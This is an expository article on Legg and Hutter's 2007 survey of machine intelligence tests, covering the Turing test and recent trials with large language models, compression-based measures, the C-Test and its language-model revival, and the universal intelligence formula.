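# Legg and Hutter's "Tests of Machine Intelligence" (2007)

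## What the survey set out to do, and its case against the Turing test

*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is a twelve-page survey of proposed tests of whether a machine is intelligent, or how intelligent it is. The best known is the Turing test, which Alan Turing described in 1950. A machine passes if people who converse with it by text cannot tell it from a human. The survey also covers offshoots of that test and others based on text compression, children's language, games, IQ questions and letter sequences. Legg and Hutter rated eleven of the proposals against twelve criteria. One was their own, a mathematical measure called universal intelligence, which combines a system's success in every task that a computer could simulate and gives simple tasks more weight.

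In 2007 Legg, who co-founded the company DeepMind three years later, worked at IDSIA, an artificial intelligence institute near Lugano in Switzerland. Hutter worked at the Australian National University and the research centre NICTA in Canberra. They wrote the survey for *50 Years of Artificial Intelligence*, a Springer volume of essays on the field's anniversary. Most of its text also appears, often word for word, in their much longer companion paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which contains the derivation of their measure and their replies to critics. The idea was already a few years old, and Fievet had presented it to readers of a French magazine in *Measuring the intelligence of a machine* (2005).

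Legg and Hutter argued that in any science, theorists build on basic definitions and methods of measurement, and practitioners use them to judge their advances. AI had no agreed definition of intelligence, and as far as they knew, nobody had even surveyed the proposed ones. Turing had deliberately avoided defining intelligence, which Legg and Hutter called a clever move, but this left researchers with a test that "tells us almost nothing about what intelligence actually is".

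Tests made for people could not serve as tests of machine intelligence. An IQ score ranks a person relative to a population, and in the companion paper Legg and Hutter point out that a population of machines has no stable distribution, because some machines may outperform others by orders of magnitude and new technology keeps changing the range of performance. Lists of hard tasks also become outdated. Mental arithmetic once seemed a hallmark of intelligence, and computers turned out to play chess well largely through brute-force search.

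Legg and Hutter wanted to know whether machines were becoming more intelligent in general. Engineers can measure progress on a single task without defining intelligence, for example by tracking a speech recogniser's error rate. But to measure general progress from the error rates on many tasks, someone has to decide which tasks count and by how much. For guidance, Legg and Hutter looked to existing definitions of intelligence, some seventy of which they had assembled in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). The common theme they saw was the ability to achieve goals in many different environments.

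### Twelve criteria and eleven tests

A test is *valid* if it measures intelligence rather than some related quantity. It is *informative* if it yields one or more numbers, rather than a pass or fail as the Turing test does. It has a *wide range* if its scale runs from very low levels of intelligence to superhuman ones, and it is *general* if one can apply it to very different systems, "everything from a fly to a machine learning algorithm". A *dynamic* test directly measures learning and adaptation over time, whereas a static test measures what the subject can already do.

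An *unbiased* test favours no culture or species, and a *universal* one does not take human abilities or behaviour as the standard. A *fundamental* test needs no revision as technology and knowledge change. A *formal* test has a precise definition, ideally a mathematical one. An *objective* test does not depend on anyone's opinion, such as a judge's, and a *fully defined* one has no parts left to specify. A *practical* test is quick and runs automatically.

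For each criterion, Legg and Hutter marked a test "yes", "debatable" or "no", or "unknown" if its inventors had not described it in enough detail. The totals below come from the marks in their companion paper.

| Test | What the machine does | Yes | Debatable | No | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Passes for a human in typed conversation | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Total Turing test | The same, with physical abilities added | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
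| Inverted Turing test | Acts as the judge and tells people from machines | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Toddler Turing test | Passes for a small child | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Linguistic complexity | Converses, and gets a grade on scales for children's language | 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Text compression | Stores a text in as few bits as possible | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Turing ratio | Competes with other programs on many tasks for a chess-style rating | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
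| Psychometric AI | Sits IQ tests and other tests for humans | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Smith's test | Solves problems from an automatic generator for a running score | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| C-Test | Completes sequences of graded complexity | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Universal intelligence | Earns rewards in all environments that a computer can simulate | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's own measure, scored highest on criteria they chose, and they admitted that some of the scores were open to debate. It got full marks on every criterion except practicality, and it was the only entry with a "yes" for being dynamic.

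The totals also count some faults more than once. The Turing test gets a "no" for general, for unbiased and for universal, all because it measures machines against humans. A reader who thinks human intelligence is the right thing to measure would strike out those three of the eight.

### The imitation game and its critics

French (2000), in *The Turing Test*, judges that Turing's paper has drawn more discussion than any other single article in computer science. Turing begins with a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a woman and a man pretending to be her, and must work out which is which without seeing them. Turing then proposes that a machine take the man's part.

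Turing also predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure is part of his forecast, not the test's pass mark. Legg and Hutter give no figure in the survey. Under the test as they describe it, if judges cannot effectively tell the machine from a person, we must conclude that it is intelligent.

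The philosopher Ned Block attacked that inference in 1981. A typed conversation of limited length can take only finitely many courses, so a table could in principle store a sensible reply for every point in every one of them. A machine that merely looked up its replies in this table would pass the test, and hardly anybody would call it intelligent. Nobody could build so large a table, but Block's argument requires only that it be logically possible. John Searle had reached a similar conclusion in 1980 with a different argument. A person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese messages, could send out good answers without understanding any of them. Both arguments imply that passing the test is not sufficient for intelligence.

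Others responded with harder tests. Stevan Harnad's Total Turing Test adds a body, so the machine must also perceive, move and handle objects as a person does. Paul Schweizer's Truly Total Turing Test, which Legg and Hutter mention but do not rate, would also require machines of that kind to develop their own language and culture instead of borrowing ours. In Stuart Watt's inverted test, the machine acts as the judge. None of these three tests rules out a look-up table in principle, because the examiner still sees only outward behaviour. To exclude such tables, David Dowe and Alan Hájek wanted to require the machine to hold its knowledge of a subject in compressed form, since a table of ready-made answers is hardly compressed at all.

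Legg and Hutter conceded that the objection applies to any test of external behaviour, and so to most intelligence tests, including their own. In the companion paper, they replied that they "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, so long as it can solve a huge range of problems. They gave Searle much the same answer, saying that they were not sure how to define understanding if it has no measurable effect on what a system can do, and that a broad enough measure of performance would pick up any such effect.

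This changes the subject more than it refutes Block, who was asking whether the machine has a mind, while Legg and Hutter ask what it can do. Judging machines by what they can do is reasonable for people who want to build capable ones. But the same standard must then apply to the Turing test, and the look-up table no longer counts against Turing either. Their case against the test therefore rests mainly on the opposite complaint, that a machine can be intelligent without passing it.

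Robert French had made that complaint in 1990. He imagined an interrogator asking how well an invented word, such as "Flugblogs", would work as the name of a breakfast cereal. People answer using half-conscious associations built up over a lifetime, and a machine without them would be detected however well it reasoned. On this view, Turing devised a test of humanness. Legg and Hutter added more everyday examples, noting that the machine has to hide its speed at arithmetic and fake typing errors, which "clearly goes against the purpose of the test". Turing had foreseen this and suggested that the machine would deliberately make mistakes in its arithmetic.

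The survey's other objections were practical. No program in 2007 was close to passing an unrestricted test, so comparing two programs by it would show only that both had failed, and almost nobody was working towards a pass. The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest, restricted the topic of conversation to make the test easier. Legg and Hutter thought this backfired, because the most successful entrants concentrated even more on faking human weaknesses. The judges were also unreliable. Some took plainly unintelligent programs for people, and in at least one case a human failed, with a judge explaining that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

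### Trials with large language models

The statement that machines were far from passing the Turing test became outdated with large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, had people chat online with a single partner and decide whether it was human. With the best prompt they tried, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games. Real people passed in 66%, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed in 22%.

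A judge with only one partner has to compare the machine with an idea of a human being, while Turing's interrogator could compare it with a real one, which makes the machine's task harder. Jones and Bergen ran Turing's three-party version in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, first released in 2025). They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Everyone played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator typed to a person and a machine on a split screen for at most five minutes, and then had to pick the human. Someone who guesses will pick the machine half the time, so a machine that people cannot distinguish from a human should score about 50%.

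The researchers gave some models only brief instructions to convince the interrogator and background such as recent news. They also gave others the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators took the machine for the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
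| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA was included as a check, since it too would have scored near 50% if the interrogators had been guessing. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with its persona to be the human more often than they chose the actual person, so it did better than an indistinguishable machine would. Jones and Bergen take this to mean that interrogators compare a witness with their own idea of a human, which a machine can fit better than many people do.

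Five minutes is short, so they repeated the test with fifteen minutes and 205 new participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Interrogators chose GPT-5 in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tried to make the game even harder for the model by running it in Finnish, a language with much less text to train on and a wide gap between its formal and colloquial forms. They predicted that judges would beat chance. They also had the model, ChatGPT 5.2, write its own role instructions, which reduces the researchers' influence on the result. Games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. The sample is small enough that a true accuracy of about two in three would still be within the margin of error. But the judges also showed no advantage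 in the 178 verdicts they gave question by question, of which 37% were right and 39% wrong.

These trials support the humanness objection better than anything available in 2007. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona raised its score from 36% to 73%, though its knowledge and capacity to reason stayed the same. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA. As the objection predicts, a capable system failed the test because it hadn't been told to play a part.

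Jones and Bergen do not think that the role of the prompt undermines the pass. They argue that every AI system needs some instructions, and that simple tricks alone cannot make a machine appear more human than half of the real people it meets. That seems right, since keeping up a persona under questioning takes competence with language and people. But they too suggest that the test is best understood as a test of humanlikeness, and their interrogators treated it that way. Small talk occurred in 61% of games and questions about knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Interrogators cited style of language more often than any other reason for their verdicts.

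Faking weakness is now part of how machines are made to pass the Turing test. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the researchers told GPT-4 not to be too knowledgeable, especially about languages and mathematics. Bergen explained in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the later models won by making mistakes as a human would. The Loebner judge who distrusted a person for knowing too much about Shakespeare was wrong, but in the three-party trials, lack of knowledge was among the most reliable signs that a witness was human.

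The results also varied with the judges, which was one of the survey's criticisms of the test. LLaMa with its persona scored 45% with undergraduates, who could ask a fellow student about campus life, and 65% with strangers from Prolific. In Finland, judges based about a third of their question-by-question verdicts on linguistic cues, most often colloquial language, and those verdicts were wrong more often than right.

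The trials do not address Block's objection, because a count of verdicts cannot reveal what goes on inside the machine. Turing had hoped his test would replace the argument about whether machines can think, but Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds that people disagree about the test itself. Some take the pass as a sign of thinking, others accept that language models passed but deny that they are intelligent, and a third group denies that they passed.

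Researchers have recently used Watt's inverted version in new ways. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), Rathi, Taylor and colleagues gave transcripts of Turing tests to both people and language models and asked them which witnesses were human. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) turns 557 pairs of conversations from the three-party trials into a fixed set of questions for automated judges. Although human conversation is still the standard, this resolves two of the survey's complaints, because the machine gets a score instead of a pass or fail and no human has to judge the conversations.

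### Occam's razor and the length of programs

Legg and Hutter found their replacement for the human yardstick inside human intelligence tests. A typical question shows the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks for the next. Nearly everyone answers 10, because the numbers go up by 2, so that the *k*th number is 2*k*. But the formula

$$2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$$

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four places, and for the fifth it gives 58. One can see how the trick works by rewriting the formula as 2*k* + 2(*k* − 1)(*k* − 2)(*k* − 3)(*k* − 4). The added product is zero at each of the first four places and 48 at the fifth. Multiplying it by other numbers produces endlessly many more formulas that fit the data and disagree about what comes next.

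So the data make 10 the right answer only when combined with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. People who set and mark intelligence tests reward the use of this principle, usually without mentioning it. The principle doesn't refer to human beings, so a tester could reward a machine for following it too.

An intelligent choice does not guarantee success. In an example from the companion paper, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, and every "Yes" wins a note. By the thirteenth, an intelligent player will have noticed the pattern and will answer "Yes", not knowing that the stranger plans to shoot anyone who does so in that round. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern may answer "No" and live. Legg and Hutter still count the first player's choice as the intelligent one. They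 think a good test rewards such choices on average over many situations.

For use in a formal test, simplicity has to become a number. The authors took it from Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. For a string of symbols *x* the definition is

$$K(x) := \min_p \{\, l(p) : \mathcal{U}(p) = x \,\}$$

Here *p* is a program, *l*(*p*) is its length, and 𝒰 is the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the program. Choosing 𝒰 is like choosing a programming language. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. The shortest program that prints a long random string is about as long as the string itself.

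The choice of reference machine has a limited effect on an object's complexity. If we switch machines, a program of fixed length lets the new machine simulate the old one, and putting this translator in front of any old program produces the same output as before. Switching can therefore raise the complexity of any object by at most the length of the translator. This hardly matters for long strings, but for short ones, such as four even numbers, the translator may be longer than everything else in the calculation, and which of two explanations is simpler may depend on the reference machine.

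Another drawback of Kolmogorov complexity is that no program can compute it for every string. If we find a program that prints *x*, the complexity of *x* is at most that program's length, but in general we cannot prove that no shorter one exists. The weight of every task in universal intelligence depends on this quantity, which is why Legg and Hutter gave their own measure a "no" for practicality, its only "no".

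## Tests based on compression and complexity

Compressing a file gives an upper bound on its Kolmogorov complexity, because the compressed file and the decompressor together form a program that prints the original. The C-Test and text compression received the most full marks in Legg and Hutter's ratings after universal intelligence, and both measure how simply something can be described.

### Text compression

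In 1999, Matthew Mahoney proposed replacing the Turing test with a text compression test. Legg and Hutter compare it to a cloze test, in which people guess the words missing from a passage. People guess better when they know more about the language and the subject.

A compressor can turn good guesses into a small file. It goes through the text one symbol at a time, and before each symbol it gives every possible next symbol a probability. If the symbol that actually comes had probability *p*, the compressor can store it in −log₂ *p* bits. A letter with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, a letter with 1/32 costs five, and a letter with 99% costs about 0.014. To unpack the file, the same predictor runs again. It makes the same predictions from the text recovered so far, and the stored bits pick out the symbol that came. The length of the whole file is the sum

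$$L = -\sum_i \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})$$

so a better predictor always makes a smaller file.

In 2007 the best compressors needed about 1.5 bits per character of English text. Legg and Hutter put the human figure at about 1 bit, an estimate of the kind Claude Shannon made in 1951 by having people guess a text letter by letter. At these rates, a 100 MB text (100 million characters) would compress to 18.75 MB and 12.5 MB respectively. Compressors used letter frequencies and some grammar, while people could also use their knowledge of the world and follow an argument.

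Legg and Hutter connect compression to the Turing test by imagining a huge collection of dialogue as the text to be compressed. A program that compresses it extremely well must be able to predict which sentences are probable at each point in a conversation. A machine fails the Turing test when it produces a sentence that a human would be unlikely to say, so the program could pass by choosing its replies according to its own probabilities.

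The claim depends heavily on the words "extremely well". Suppose a program needs 0.05 more bits per character than a perfect predictor of human dialogue would. That loss is small when compressing a file, but over 3,000 characters typed by a human witness it adds up to 150 bits, and a judge who knew both sets of probabilities could tell that witness from the machine almost with certainty. Real judges don't know these probabilities, which is why imperfect predictors can fool them.

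Legg and Hutter's one criticism of compression tests was that a program good at compressing text might not easily lead to a general AI.

### The Hutter Prize

Hutter has paid for better compressors since 2006 through the Hutter Prize. The contest's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, says that intelligence is a slippery concept while "file sizes are hard numbers", and that Wikipedia is a good snapshot of what people know. The first contest used 100 MB of Wikipedia. The best result fell from 1.47 bits per character in March 2006 to 1.32 in May 2007, which was already below the survey's figure for English, and to 1.22 in 2017.

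In 2020 Hutter increased the text to 1 GB and the prize fund from €50,000 to €500,000. A winner earns €5,000 for each per cent of improvement. Three entrants or teams broke the record in June and July 2026. The last, Vladimir Ivanov, reduced the total to 100,424,672 bytes, or 0.80 bits per character. This is lower than the human figure, but the two are hard to compare because a longer file gives a compressor more to learn from and Wikipedia's source text contains a lot of repetitive markup.

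The Hutter Prize counts the size of the decompressor as well as the compressed file. Without this rule, an entrant could hide the whole text inside the decompressor and submit an empty file. But the rule also shuts out large language models. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on gwern.net, calculates that a model that is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte needs about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its size. The contest also limits entrants to about one processor core and less than 10 GB of memory.

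The winning programs have therefore stayed small. *cmix-obias*, which held the record for five days in July 2026, descends from a line of older compressors called PAQ and cmix. Its additions include a neural network component with 23,002 bytes of trained weights. Such programs compress Wikipedia very well but do nothing else, which supports Legg and Hutter's doubt. The gwern.net essay finds almost no visible influence of the prize on mainstream AI in twenty years. It suggests that entrants should instead predict future Wikipedia edits, which no program can have memorised.

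### Language models as compressors

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one), so the coding method described above can turn it into a compressor. Delétang, Hutter and colleagues showed in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2024) that this works even outside language. Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, compressed image patches to 43% of their size, compared with 59% for the image format PNG. These figures leave out the size of the model, which can be far larger than the data. Nacrith, a recent compressor built on a small language model, stores *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in 0.92 bits per character, but it needs about 500 MB of weights to unpack the 152 KB book. The model has also very probably seen the book in training.

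For a test of intelligence, it matters more whether models that compress better are also more capable. Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared about thirty public models in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) and found that average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell. This is good evidence that better compression goes with greater ability among language models, but the study included no other kind of program, so it isn't evidence that any good compressor would be capable.

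AI companies measure the same quantity and call it pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. As Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. Dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits per token.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes building modern AI as training a compressor on a very large body of data, with most other methods merely "harnessing" the resulting intelligence. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results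 in mathematics. These losses mean that the typical probability (the geometric mean) the models gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

That is a modest change in prediction for an enormous change in ability. This may be partly because some of any text is unpredictable in principle, and nobody knows how much. 杨 (2026) reports, in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, that Pachocki says a tiny fall in loss may bring a large gain in intelligence close to the limit of what can be predicted. If so, loss can rank models, but equal reductions in loss do not mean equal gains in ability.

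Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that it had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. There is also little held-out data, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a worry that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

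The years when loss fell slowly are better evidence about Legg and Hutter's doubt than the years when it fell quickly. The same blog points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from work done after pretraining, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and is rewarded for success.

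Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied with this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calling loss an excellent research tool but noting that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. The comparison below, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), sets the loss of four OpenAI models beside their scores on an index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
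|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Of the four models, GPT-4.5 is the best compressor but ranks third in capability. GPT-4o and o3 compress almost equally well but are 22 points apart in capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning.

Pachocki could answer that o3's abilities were latent in its compressor and that the later training only brought them out. The table doesn't show whether that is true. But someone who knew only the compression score would have ranked these systems wrongly, which is a serious fault in a test of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's criticism was about whether a powerful compressor would *easily* become a general AI. Language models have shown that a compressor trained on enough text is an excellent starting point,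 probably a better one than most researchers expected in 2007. But the raw predictors still needed further training to solve hard problems reliably.

### Smith's test

Warren Smith's test uses many separate problems, generated by an algorithm, instead of one long text. The agent gives an answer, and the generator returns a score for it. The agent can then try the same problem again or add that score to its total and move on to the next problem. Each exchange counts as one time step, and the agent's intelligence is its total score as a function of time. Retrying a problem can raise the agent's score on it but leaves less time for other problems.

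Smith restricted the problems to the class P to keep the test feasible. Legg and Hutter write in the survey that the solution of such a problem must be "verifiable in polynomial time", meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This is a slip, because that definition describes the class NP. P contains the problems a computer can *solve* in polynomial time, as the companion paper says.

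The difference matters for Legg and Hutter's first objection. They saw no reason to build a practical restriction into the definition of intelligence. If a breakthrough let agents also solve some of the hard problems in NP, they argued, those agents would surely be more intelligent, but Smith's definition would not reflect this. With the survey's wording, the objection makes no sense, because the test would already contain those problems.

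Their second objection was that Smith had not said what the problems should be. He suggested that researchers invent problems and add them to a common pool. The scores would then depend on what people happened to contribute. For example, a pool full of arithmetic problems would favour calculators.

### The C-Test

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado had presented a solution to this problem in 1998. Their C-Test consists of letter sequences like those in IQ tests, and a formula decides how hard each one is. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so they used Levin complexity:

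$$Kt(x) := \min_p \{\, l(p) + \log_2 \tau(p) : \mathcal{U}(p) = x \,\}$$

Here *l*(*p*) is again the length of the program and τ(*p*) is the number of steps it takes to run.

Levin complexity includes the logarithm of running time because it measures how hard an unknown rule is to discover by search. A systematic searcher can try all programs, short ones first, and allow each more and more running time. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try, and a program that runs twice as long takes twice as long to test. The search therefore finds program *p* after at most about 2^*l*(*p*) · τ(*p*) steps, and the logarithm of that number is *l*(*p*) + log₂ τ(*p*). Levin complexity is also computable, because a program that lists the sequence gives a first upper limit, and the searcher can abandon any program that runs too long to beat it.

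The companion paper contains some of the items. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m, since each letter is three places after the last, and has complexity 9. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has complexity 12. It alternates between a, z, y, x, which runs backwards through the alphabet, and a, c, e, g, which moves forwards two letters at a time.

An item must also have only one reasonable answer, so the C-Test admits a sequence only if no rival rule of similar length continues it differently. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives a, b, b, c, c as a sequence that fails. The next letter is c if the rule is to write the first letter once, the second twice and the third three times, but d if the rule is to write a once and every later letter twice. These rules are about equally short, so the C-Test excludes the sequence. The formula that continues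 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58 does not count as a rival, because it is far longer than "add two".

Legg and Hutter considered this approach to testing "the most natural". They reported that the C-Test had given intuitively reasonable results when people took it, and as far as they knew, no other formal definition of intelligence had produced a usable test. They criticized the test for being passive, since the subject only completes a sequence and the answer has no effect on what comes next. They wrote that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator", because actions change the future. They made the same complaint about Smith's test, even though it lets an agent learn from its score and try again.

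The C-Test has another weakness, which Legg and Hutter raise only against IQ tests for machines. Its formula for difficulty makes the questions fair, but they are all of one type, so a program written only to find patterns in letter sequences might do well on the test and be useless at everything else.

### A C-Test for language models

Hernández-Orallo returned to the idea in October 2026. Benchmarks were becoming less useful as models solved them, and people were finding it hard to write questions that were too hard for the best models and still be sure of the answers. His new test, C-Test ONE, lets a weak examiner set questions for a much stronger candidate, because the examiner generates the sequence from a rule, while the candidate has to infer the rule from the sequence.

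The original test used a very simple computer as its reference machine, so a rule such as "the kings and queens of England" would have needed an enormous program. In the new test, the reference machine is a language model and the programs are instructions in plain English. Hernández-Orallo calculates an instruction's length in bits as in the compression test, by adding up −log₂ *p* over its tokens, where *p* is each token's probability under the reference model. Common phrases therefore add fewer bits than unusual ones.

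Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model from Google, invented the rules. One was to take the first letter of each chemical element's symbol, which gives H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N. An item then had to pass three checks:

1. The same model had to produce the same sequence from the rule consistently over repeated attempts.
2. The visible part of the sequence had to be long enough to exclude rivals. After H, H, L, B, B, C, the rule might be to repeat those six letters for ever, so the test must show more.
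3. The reference model, given the visible part and a hint such as "chemical elements", had to continue the sequence correctly. The difficulty of the item is the cost in bits of the cheapest hint that works, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model used in working it out.

The candidates see the sequence without the hint and must get all of the next five terms right. A small model can therefore certify an item that it could not have solved on its own.

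The reference machine was Qwen3-14B, a model small enough to run on a modest graphics card. Of 151 items, 107 passed the first check, 71 the second and 51 the third. Twelve language models took the test. Difficulty and success had a rank correlation of −0.79, where −1 would mean that success always fell as difficulty rose. The models tended to fail on items that required many transformations and little recall of facts.

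This result is only partly due to the formula. Without the running time, which Levin added to program length, the correlation is −0.78, so including it made almost no difference here. Even the number of bits needed to encode the visible sequence, which ignores the rule, gives a correlation of −0.68. The hint adds information, but much of the difficulty is apparent from how unusual the sequence looks.

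Hernández-Orallo defines a model's ability as the difficulty, in bits, at which it would get half the items right. For the ten models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks covering a wide range of tasks, this measure correlated with the index at +0.76. That is impressive for a test of 51 letter and word puzzles, but ten models are few, and some were much weaker than the rest, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

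The strongest candidate was GPT-5.6 Sol. Its fitted success rate falls below one in three at 190 bits, and the hardest certified item is at 380. Each additional bit doubles the search, so in principle the test could measure much stronger models. But Hernández-Orallo himself acknowledges that the range between 190 and 380 bits contains few items. The range also depends on the reference machine. With Phi-4, another model of the same size, it shrinks to between 178 and 187 bits. With the smaller Qwen3-8B it disappears, because that model could not certify the hard items. The choice of reference machine matters a great deal for short hints in practice, although in theory it hardly matters for long strings.

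The procedure also cannot guarantee that the hint it finds is the simplest, so an item may be easier than its score indicates. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote and checked the items and was also one of the twelve candidates. The items are in English and draw mainly on Western culture, which Hernández-Orallo accepts in order to make complexity meaningful to people. This makes the test less neutral than the original, whose neutrality attracted Legg and Hutter. Their objection to passive tests still applies, since every item is a sequence to complete. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step, with their difficulty measured by the complexity of the winning strategy.

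## The universal intelligence measure and attempts to use it

Subjects taking the C-Test only have to complete a sequence. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure in which the subject also has to act. They started from the informal definition that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and in the companion paper they turned it into a formula term by term.

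### From a sentence to a formula

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Rewards replace instructions because a machine, like a dog, may not understand language. The agent has to learn for itself what earns a reward.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins each round. The agent guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, another guess may be better, and an intelligent agent would notice this after some rounds and switch.

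The agent's success in an environment is its expected total reward, written *V*. Adding up rewards raises the question of how patient an agent should be. One agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per round. After 100 rounds the first is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second is ahead by 936 to 900. Researchers usually handle this by discounting later rewards at a fixed rate. But at a discount of 5% per round, an agent hardly plans more than 20 rounds ahead, and whatever the rate, some task requires planning further ahead. Legg and Hutter instead admitted only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so no discount is needed.

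The "wide range" became the set *E* of all environments that meet this condition and that a computer could simulate. These environments may involve chance, as with the coins, as long as a program can compute the probabilities.

A single score has to combine the values of *V* from all these environments. A plain average is impossible because *E* is infinite. Equal positive weights would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would make every score zero. Some environments must therefore count for more than others, and Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones, so that following Occam's razor helps an agent on average.

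The weight of an environment μ is 2 to the power of −*K*(μ), where *K*(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit of program length halves the weight. The universal intelligence of an agent π is the weighted sum

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

The weights reflect how complex an environment is, not how hard it is. A complex environment can be easy, for example if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

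Legg and Hutter argued that the formula puts simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores very low. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores low, because it can only play chess, which the formula gives a small weight because it is complex. A basic learner, which keeps a table of the actions that brought the most reward after each observation, scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. An agent that plans ahead can score higher still. For example, in a game where climbing a slide brings no reward but sliding down brings much more than resting at the bottom, an agent that considers only the next reward will rest. Legg and Hutter argued for this ordering informally, since nobody can calculate the actual scores.

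AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described some years earlier, gets the highest score. It considers every environment that could have produced its experience so far, gives each the same weight as the formula does, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Υ is the reward an agent can expect when the environment is drawn with those weights, so no agent can score higher than one that maximises this expectation. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from the equations for AIXI, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that the measure is right. Nobody can build AIXI, because its weights are uncomputable.

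### The choice of reference machine

An invented example with three environments shows how the sum works. A specialist earns the full reward in the third environment and nothing in the other two. A generalist earns 0.6 in each of the first two. The length of each environment's shortest program depends on the reference machine, and the table gives these lengths for two machines.

| Environment | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Bits on machine A | Bits on machine B |
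|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.6 | 3 | 6 |
| Second | 0 | 0.6 | 5 | 8 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

On machine A, the specialist scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001, and the generalist scores 0.6 × (1/8 + 1/32), or about 0.094. On machine B, the same two agents rank in the opposite order, with the specialist scoring 0.5 and the generalist about 0.012.

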